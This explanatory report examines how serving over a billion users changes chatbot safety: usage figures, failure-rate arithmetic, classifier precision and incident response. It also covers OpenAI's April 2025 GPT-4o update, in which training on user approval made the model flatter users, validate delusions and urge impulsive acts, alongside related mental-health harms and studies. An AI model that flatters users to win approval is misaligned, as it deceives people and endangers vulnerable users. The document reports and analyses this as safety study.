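# Consumer chatbots with hundreds of millions of users: how scale changes the risks and what companies are expected to do about safety

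## How many people use chatbots, and what the numbers do to risk

A consumer chatbot is a program that talks with the public in ordinary language, by text or voice. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to produce fitting replies. People use chatbots to draft letters, do homework, write code, ask about symptoms and talk about their lives. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Its main American rivals are Google's Gemini, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude.

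ChatGPT now has more than a billion users a week, and that scale changes what safety work involves. A failure too rare to show up in testing can still affect thousands of people every week. Users share a small number of models, so one bad update can reach all of them at once. The company also holds the conversations, a few of which contain signs of a coming suicide or attack, so it has to decide what to look for and how to respond.

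### The user counts

OpenAI reports weekly active users, the number of different people or accounts that use a service at least once in a given week. ChatGPT had 100 million within a year of its launch and 200 million in August 2024, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Growth then sped up, reaching about 400 million in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* reports 500 million by the end of March and 700 million in August. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's developer conference that ChatGPT had passed 800 million, which Willison (2025) recorded from the audience in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. By late February 2026, ChatGPT had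 more than 900 million.

The date OpenAI reached a billion users depends on which products and what time period are counted. On July 31, 2026, OpenAI announced more than a billion "active users", but the announcement gave no time period, and CTV News reported that the number covered all of the company's products, including its programming tool Codex. A month later, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. The company had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated September 29, gives the most recent figure, "our collective 1.2B weekly users".

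The figure of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, about one for every seven people alive, counts some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers in which the company counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. Under that method, someone with separate accounts for work and home counts twice, and someone who uses a phone and a laptop without logging in might too. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of the number of individuals. The uncertainty is tolerable for questions of risk, because even if a quarter of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, 900 million people would remain.

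Most rivals publish monthly figures. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to results from Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Meta AI claimed a billion monthly users in May 2025, and Meta has given no total since. Grok had 117 million in March 2026. The Meta AI and Grok figures come from a comparison by The News in Data that includes no Chinese chatbots.

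A service's monthly and weekly user counts can differ widely. If 600 million people open a service every week and another 400 million open it just once a month, it has a billion monthly users but only around 700 million weekly users, because about a quarter of the occasional users open it in any one week. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how often people come back, which companies seldom publish. Without that information, all one can say is that a service's monthly count is at least as large as its weekly count in the same month. For example, ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), about two months before OpenAI reported a billion weekly users for the product. Laws can use either period.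 The European Union's threshold for its strictest duties on search engines is an average of 45 million monthly users within the EU.

Companies also differ in what they count as use. Sensor Tower, applying one method to every app, estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google was announcing 900 million. Gemini and Meta AI are both built into products that billions of people already had, and someone who taps the assistant's button once in a messaging app may count the same as someone who talks to it every night, though the nightly user is far more exposed to potential harm. Message counts would be a better guide than user counts, but outsiders have little access to them. Comscore, a measurement company, estimated that ChatGPT's share of American prompts across seven assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to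 30%. Rijo notes that Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error.

### How the product earns money

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. In early December 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had over 100 million paying users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. That is roughly one in twelve weekly users. In March OpenAI (2026) reported revenue of $2 billion a month, with more than 40% of it from business customers. Advertising, a newer source of revenue, appears only on the free tier and a cheaper paid plan called Go. It reached an annual rate of $1 billion in revenue less than 200 days after launch. The system picks ads to fit the current conversation. OpenAI says advertisers do not see private conversations and have no influence on the answers.

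*The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's income rises with use, and that people on individual plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. This matters for safety because a company that earns more when people use its product more has a reason to want long and frequent conversations, and some of the people most at risk have such conversations. Whether the incentive has shaped any particular product decision would need separate evidence.

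### Expected cases, and the difference between a count and a rate

The expected number of cases is the rate multiplied by the number of users. If a failure affects one user in a million each week, a service with 1.2 billion weekly users would have about 1,200 cases a week.

| Failure rate per user per week | 1 million users | 100 million users | 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 120,000 |
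| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1 | 12 |

At the rate in the bottom row, one case per 100 million users each week, a company with a million users would see a case about once in two years and might reasonably treat it as a one-off. At ChatGPT's size, the same rate produces a dozen cases a week. If the cases arise independently, the chance of a week with none is about six in a million.

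The multiplication gives an average, which doesn't show whether cases arrive steadily or all at once. Suppose that a company ships one update a week, that one update in a hundred has a serious flaw, and that the flaw harms one user in 10,000 before the next update replaces it. With 1.2 billion users, the long-run average is also 1,200 cases a week, but all the harm falls in one week out of 100, when 120,000 people are affected. Companies need steady monitoring and staffing to handle independent failures, and slow releases and a quick way to reverse updates to limit failures from a shared cause. A service with one central model has both kinds of failure, and a good average record is little help in judging its exposure to the second.

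The number of people using ChatGPT each week grew twelvefold between late 2023 and September 2026. If the rate of harm per user had stayed the same, the number of people harmed would also have grown twelvefold. To show that the product had become more dangerous to individual users, one would need to compare rates of harm, using counts of cases and users gathered in the same way over the same periods.

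If reporters find 40 incidents in a year when a service averages 400 million weekly users, and 80 in a later year when it averages a billion, the number of reported incidents has doubled but the rate per user has fallen by a fifth. A company that halves its failure rate while tripling its audience can truthfully announce an improvement, even though 50% more people are being harmed.

The rate can change as a service grows. People may use it more heavily, as Friar's figures suggest, or for more personal things. Later users may differ from early ones in age or health, and the model changes every few months. Reporting changes too. Once the first case of a kind has made the news, journalists and lawyers start to look for others, so the number of known cases rises even if nothing else does. In any week, some of a billion people will fall gravely ill, attempt suicide or commit a crime, and some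 of them will have talked to a chatbot beforehand. Only some of those cases, perhaps a small share, count as harm from the chatbot.

### What a clean test result leaves open

Before a release, companies run offline evaluations, which test the chatbot on prepared conversations rather than real ones. If such a test finds no failures, how high could the true failure rate still be?

Let the true rate be *p* and the number of test conversations *n*. The chance that a single conversation passes is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result, at the customary 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

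(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the true rate may still be as high as 3 in 100,000.

A failure rate of up to three in 100,000 messages would be excellent for a product with a few thousand users. But if 700 million people each send about 26 messages a week, the service handles about 18 billion messages, and the same rate means up to 540,000 failures a week. With 1.2 billion people writing at the same pace, it means up to about 930,000.

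That number is a ceiling, and the true figure may be far lower or even zero. It also rests on several assumptions:

- The test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. In practice people write prepared tests in advance, and real users bring slang, other languages, and situations nobody thought of.
- One test corresponds to one message. If a failure only develops over weeks of talk, a test of single exchanges will miss it however many exchanges it includes.
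- Whoever grades the test recognizes every failure.
- The released model is the one that was in the test, with the same instructions and the same memory features.

When any of these breaks down, the true rate can exceed 3/*n* without the test giving any hint of it.

More testing of the same sort does not close the gap. To be 95% confident of no more than one failure a week in 18 billion messages, a company would need 54 billion tests without a failure, equal to three weeks of the service's traffic. Targeted tests work much better. Suppose that one message in a thousand comes from someone in distress, and that the company spends its 100,000 tests on realistic versions of those messages. If it finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3 in 100,000, or 540 of the 18 million such messages each week. This is why evaluators concentrate on situations they already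 fear. Targeted tests miss the situations evaluators have not imagined, and for those a company depends on watching production traffic, meaning users' actual conversations with the released product.

### Why most flags are false

Staff can't read billions of messages, so companies monitor them with classifiers, automated systems that sort conversations into categories such as "possible self-harm". A classifier's recall is the share of truly concerning conversations that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly concerning. When concerning conversations are rare, a classifier can have high recall and make few errors but still have low precision, contrary to what people tend to assume.

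Suppose a million users have one conversation each, and 1,500 of them are at risk. That prevalence, 0.15%, matches OpenAI's estimate for weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Suppose also that a classifier flags 95% of the at-risk conversations (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

The classifier catches 1,425 of the 1,500 people at risk and misses 75. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, which adds 9,985 false positives. Only 1,425 of its 11,410 flags are therefore correct, a precision of about 12%. Precision is this low because the group not at risk is more than 600 times larger, so even a 1% error rate produces far more false positives than true ones.

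The workload grows with the number of users, but precision does not get worse, because it depends on prevalence and the classifier's error rates. At 1.2 billion users, the same system would raise 13.7 million flags a week and miss 90,000 people at risk. If trained human reviewers each read 500 flagged conversations a week, the company would need more than 27,000 of them to read every one.

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 59%, but a company usually does this by raising the threshold for a flag, which misses more people at risk. A second classifier can recheck what the first one flags. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, precision rises to 72%, while overall recall falls from 95% to 85.5%. At 1.2 billion users, that still leaves over two million flags a week. The gain is smaller if both classifiers make the same mistakes, such as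 misreading dark jokes or crime fiction.

Rarer dangers are much harder to flag accurately. If ten users in a million were planning violence, the original classifier would flag nine or ten of them along with about 10,000 others, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be right.

The harm from a false positive depends on what the company does next. Showing a helpline number to someone who was writing a short story causes brief irritation. A law enforcement referral, in which the company reports a user to the police on its own initiative, could bring officers to the door of somebody who has done nothing wrong. A precision of 12% may therefore be acceptable for showing helpline numbers but indefensible for police referrals. Arguments about whether a company "knew" about a user often depend on whether a trained person had read the conversation, because one flag among millions gives the company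 much weaker knowledge.

### Incident response

Some failures will get through both the tests and the classifiers. Incident response means noticing these failures, containing them, telling the people affected, fixing them and reporting on them.

Safety failures can be hard to notice. The first sign may be a shift in a monitored number, a run of complaints, a reporter's email or a lawsuit. Staff then have to work out whether the problem is real, how many people it affects and how badly, and someone needs the authority to act before the answers are complete. At ChatGPT's size, a failure that harms one in 100,000 weekly users harms about 12,000 people a week, or about 1,700 for each day spent deciding what to do.

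Containing the failure often means a rollback, which replaces a released model or feature with its earlier version. Because a chatbot company controls its product centrally, it can change what every user gets within hours, whereas a car maker with a faulty brake has to wait for millions of owners to bring in their cars. If no earlier version is safe, the company can switch off a feature, restrict it to certain users or block certain requests. None of these measures can withdraw advice that someone has already followed or an image that strangers have already copied.

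The company next notifies the people affected and, where the law requires it, the authorities. A company with a billion accounts, most of them free, may know little about who was harmed beyond a login or a cookie. To repair the fault, the company finds and fixes the cause, then adds a test that would have caught it, so that the next release does not bring the fault back. Finally, the company explains what happened, when it knew and what it changed. Outsiders depend heavily on that account because the company holds all the conversations, flags and user counts.

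## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the chatbot began to praise its users and agree with them to an absurd degree. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. Its tests had looked good, but ordinary users noticed the problem almost at once, so the problem was too common to have been missed for lack of test conversations.

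### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its second and fuller account, dated May 2. Altman posted on X that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and said little about it in the release notes.

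Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts.

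Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not working as intended. Late that night they reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, but left the model itself unchanged. On Monday, April 28, they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Neither this account nor the later one gives the number of people who used the faulty version.

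### How training came to reward flattery

After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it on examples of ideal responses written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system rates them and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which may include one for correctness, one for safety and one for whether users like the answer. When the signals conflict, their relative weights determine what the model learns.

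The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also reward answers that please them. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the training system compares a frank answer with a flattering one.

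| | Primary signal | User feedback | Total, weights 90% and 10% | Total, weights 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The primary signal gives the frank answer a higher score in both cases. But once user feedback makes up more than a third of the total, the flattering answer scores higher overall, and training pushes the model toward it. Because training repeats this adjustment many times, a small difference in score can produce a large change in behavior.

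User feedback was probably not the only cause. The same update also changed memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations, and how recent the model's training data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

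### Why the release went ahead

Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

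OpenAI then gave the remaining candidates to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

This test was flawed because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. OpenAI judged A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on all of these, whether by helping people or by flattering them, so a larger test group would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

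Experienced staff also talked with the model in an informal "vibe check", which OpenAI and the Times describe differently. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some worried about a change in tone and style and some felt the behavior was slightly off. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss HH's sycophancy. If the employees are right, managers had been told what the problem was, and "slightly off" understates the warning.

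OpenAI's managers released the update because its test results were favorable, despite the concerns of a few experts. The company later called this the wrong decision. Its procedures made the mistake more likely because problems with a model's personality and behavior did not formally block a release. Testers who disliked the model's manner had to argue against good results without any measurements to support their objection.

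### One model in place of many advisers

People have always received flattering advice from friends, consultants and fortune tellers. Suppose 500,000 human advisers have 1,000 clients each, and each adviser has an independent 1% chance of flattering all their clients in a given week. In a typical week, about 5,000 advisers, give or take 150, would flatter their clients, and about five million people would get bad advice. If one model with the same 1% chance served all 500 million clients, it would flatter everybody in about one week out of 100 and nobody in the other weeks.

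Independence among advisers also protects the individual client, who can ask a second adviser when the first seems too kind. During that weekend in April, a user who asked a friend to put the same question to ChatGPT would have reached the same flattering model. Human advisers are not fully independent either, since they share textbooks and fashions, but they do not all change their manner on the same day. OpenAI wrote of its responsibility "with so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

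Having one model also made the repair fast, because nobody had to find and retrain 5,000 advisers. But every user got the same imperfect repair. OpenAI went back to a late-March version, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

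HH was easier to catch than a gradual change would have been, because it arrived suddenly and users could compare it with the week before. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but OpenAI had no system for measuring how common such conversations were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

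### What OpenAI changed

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, train the model away from sycophancy and let more people test updates before release. In its second account, which was more specific about launch decisions, it said that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could now block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good and the evidence of a problem was a matter of judgment. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer an early version to volunteers, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

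OpenAI also promised to let users choose from several default personalities, and it had introduced them by the autumn. This choice makes users less dependent on any one personality, but a fault in the underlying model can still affect everyone.

By 2026 OpenAI was testing new models under conditions much closer to real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method in a paper and a shorter post, both called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each one off at a certain point and have the new model write the next response. They can then count how often a given kind of misbehavior appears and look for kinds nobody had listed.

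The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. According to The Decoder, the researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they could see any data on real use, then checked them after the release. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 92% of the time.

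Replaying requests would have clearly shown GPT-4o's flattery if someone had scored the responses for it. The method is worse at detecting very rare failures. Even if one model had no failures in all 1.3 million conversations, by the rule of three its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3 in a million, or some 42,000 failures a week among 18 billion messages. The test also reveals little about how conversations with the new model would develop over weeks, because the new model writes only the next response in a conversation that an older model helped to shape.

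OpenAI has also moved its safety tests closer to ordinary use. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, it measured safety at the settings where the model reasons least before answering, because most people use those. It tested a later model, GPT-6 Astra, partly on difficult requests from real users. OpenAI runs these tests itself and chooses what they measure.

### The human cost and the measure of return visits

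HH was live for less than a week, but people had been talking for months to versions of GPT-4o that validated them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. ChatGPT had told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. By the time of the investigation, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

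The reporters did not limit their count to those few days, so it does not measure what HH did. Like any list of known cases, it also cannot be used to calculate a rate. It does show that some people were in serious trouble while OpenAI was not looking for them.

Altman said that serious problems affect a very small percentage of users, those in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told the Times that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Among 500 million users, that would be 25 to 75 million people, though most of them will never have a delusion about a chatbot.

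The investigation also reported that OpenAI had begun tracking the share of people who returned each day or week. By April 2025 this was an important measure of success for ChatGPT, and it was one of the results that favored HH. The company therefore released a harmful update partly because of an engagement measure. That measure could not distinguish people who came back for useful answers from people who came back for praise, so relying on it does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a flattering chatbot.

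OpenAI defends tracking how often users return. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for. After the rollback, it had changed how it used feedback, and it began to show reminders to take a break during long sessions. It still tracked whether users came back each day, week or month, as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, gave the Times the same explanation and described the company's aim as "healthy engagement".

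In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more, but it is still a reason to be cautious about treating more frequent use as success.

The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent a message declaring a "Code Orange" over competition, according to four employees with access to it. Turley wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

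### An experiment on the effects of flattery

Most users will never have a crisis, but flattery may still affect how they treat other people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested this on quarrels between people.

In the most realistic experiment in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 American participants each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. To limit distress, the researchers steered them toward relatively low-stakes conflicts. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do or tended to disapprove. Participants then rated themselves and the chatbot on seven-point scales.

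| Outcome | Sycophantic version compared with the other |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the responses | about 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again for similar questions | 13% higher |

People preferred the chatbot that left them less willing to reconcile. A company that chose between the two versions by ratings and return visits, as OpenAI had with HH, would therefore choose the wrong one.

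Two further experiments, with 1,605 participants, used imagined conflicts and found larger effects on both judgments. In one, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. A label reminding users they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to help much.

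The experiments compared a chatbot that approves with one that disapproves and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as agreement. The main outcomes were also intentions stated after a single conversation, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether participants apologized or went back to the chatbot.

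Even a modest effect would matter at ChatGPT's size. If 1% of 500 million weekly users asked about a quarrel, five million people a week would get advice of this kind, and few would have reason to complain. A search for emergencies would not find such harm. The researchers argue that market forces alone are unlikely to correct it, and suggest that regulators could require audits of a model's behavior before release.

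### The retirement of GPT-4o

Despite its problems, GPT-4o had devoted users. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most people. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold, and protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something close to it, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who ran a creative business called the model a partner and its sudden removal a huge blow. Others objected mainly to having no say in which model they talked to. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the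 protest's hashtag, so the percentages describe the protesters and not ChatGPT users in general.

GPT-4o remained available for another six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that it had improved the personality of newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If half of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users opened it on a given day, 0.1% of them would still be 450,000 people.

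*OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reported that over 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o. One woman told the BBC that she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promises about how long the model would stay available and how much notice users would get. Users got about two weeks' notice. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until April 3.

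*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that by then GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default. Users had a long time to build habits around the model's manner. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the movement and found that users often disputed whether the newer models were adequate replacements. A company may consider a newer version better on every test and still take away something that some users relied on.

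It is less clear what the protesters had lost. Many believed the newer models had less empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on 14 emotionally difficult scenarios and found no statistically significant difference in empathy across 2,100 scored responses. The comparison did not include GPT-5.2, the model most users had moved to, and an empathy score may not measure what someone valued after months of conversation.

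The April 2025 rollback removed a version that was a few days old, and users needed that to happen quickly. Removing GPT-4o after 21 months called for more time, but keeping it available longer also carried a risk. Some of the people most attached to it may have been harmed by its constant validation, and they would have kept talking to it.

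## OpenAI's estimate of how many users are in distress

By autumn 2025, OpenAI had begun counting signs of mental distress in ChatGPT conversations, something it was not yet doing that spring, when GPT-4o was flattering its users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), dated October 27, estimates how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week and reports that a retrained version of GPT-5 responds to them better. The estimates give a rough idea of how many people a failure in handling such conversations could affect. They are weaker evidence of how well ChatGPT responds to those people, and they cannot show whether it contributes to their distress.

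### From percentages to people

OpenAI estimated separate rates for possible signs of psychosis or mania, explicit signs that someone is planning or intends suicide, and unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions, and mania is a state of extreme energy and poor judgment.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
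|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the rates into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's audience at the time of 800 million users. Since then, the audience has grown by half and OpenAI has replaced the default model. The last column assumes that the rates have not changed, which outsiders cannot check. Two later OpenAI posts, *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), describe new tests and safeguards but include no new estimate of prevalence.

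One person can show several of these signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. At 800 million users, the total is between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 2.96 million, if they do not overlap. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* described the second and third rows together as "millions of people". That is correct only if no more than a third of the people in each group also belong to the other.

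OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.03% show signs of attachment. At an average of 26 messages per user a week, that is about four such messages a week from each person with signs of psychosis or mania, and about five from each person with signs of attachment. A system that checks messages one at a time therefore has few chances to notice each person.

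On suicide, the user figure of 1.2 million covers only people who show explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure, 0.05%, also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI didn't say how many users show any of these signs, but the number is presumably larger than 1.2 million.

### How OpenAI counted

OpenAI describes a five-step process. Staff identify the kinds of harm that could occur, then begin to measure them with tests, real conversations and user research. Outside mental health experts review the definitions. OpenAI then retrains the model and changes the product, and measures again to see whether the changes worked.

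OpenAI takes its definitions from detailed written guides, which it calls taxonomies. Each guide describes a type of sensitive conversation and what good and bad responses look like. The mental health guide covers psychosis and mania as well as milder signs, such as an isolated delusion. The guide on emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs that someone is attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. A looser definition of attachment would raise the 0.15% figure even if no user behaved differently.

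OpenAI uses human review alongside classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). The prevalence estimates also depend on an automated system that flags conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the flags are false. False positives raise the estimates, while missed cases lower them.

Let *s* be the share of users the system flags, *t* the true share, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The flags include the true cases the system catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake, so *s* = *rt* + *f*(1 − *t*). Solving for the true share gives:

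*t* = (*s* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With invented error rates, a system that flags 0.15% of users could be consistent with very different numbers of people in danger.

| False positive rate | Recall | True share | People at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.28% | 2.2 million |
| 0.05% | 90% | 0.11% | 890,000 |
| 0.10% | 90% | 0.06% | 440,000 |

The third row assumes five more false positives per 10,000 harmless users than the second, which cuts the estimate in half. OpenAI may have corrected its figures for such errors, but its post doesn't give its recall or false positive rate. OpenAI does warn that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly. The 1.2 million figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

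### Real use, automated tests and clinicians' ratings

OpenAI's headline claim was that the retrained model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's guidelines, a range based on production traffic. The post also reports results from automated tests and from clinicians, and each of the three sets of results measures something different.

| Subject | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Automated test score, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
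|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

The first column comes closest to what users experience, but it contains only relative changes, and the post does not give the underlying rate. If ChatGPT had mishandled 10% of conversations about suicide before the update, a 65% fall would leave 3.5%. If it had mishandled 1%, the same fall would leave 0.35%. For 1.2 million people with one such conversation each week, that would mean 42,000 failures a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

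The automated scores come from offline evaluations with more than 1,000 conversations on each subject. OpenAI chose conversations likely to provoke a bad response, and made the tests hard enough that its models would not yet score near 100%. This is a sensible way to compare two models, since a test that both pass cannot show which is better. But because the tests are deliberately hard, the scores are not success rates for ordinary conversations, as OpenAI warned.

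Despite the warning, ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that, by OpenAI's own admission, ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. The 9% is the share of responses that failed the hard test. OpenAI graded them on several conditions, so a response could fail even if it included a helpline number.

The failure rate in real conversations could be very different from the rate in the test. If 2% of real conversations about suicide were as hard as those in the test, and ChatGPT failed 9% of them but only 0.5% of the rest, it would fail 0.67% overall. Among 1.2 million people, about 8,000 would get an inadequate response, compared with 108,000 if the 9% rate applied to everyone. The 2% and 0.5% figures are invented, and the real rate could be higher or lower.

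For the last column, psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses to serious situations. They belonged to a network of nearly 300 clinicians whom OpenAI consults. More than 170 clinicians in the network had helped with the research by rating responses, writing ideal ones or giving advice. The raters brought outside expertise, but the same network had helped OpenAI decide what a good response was.

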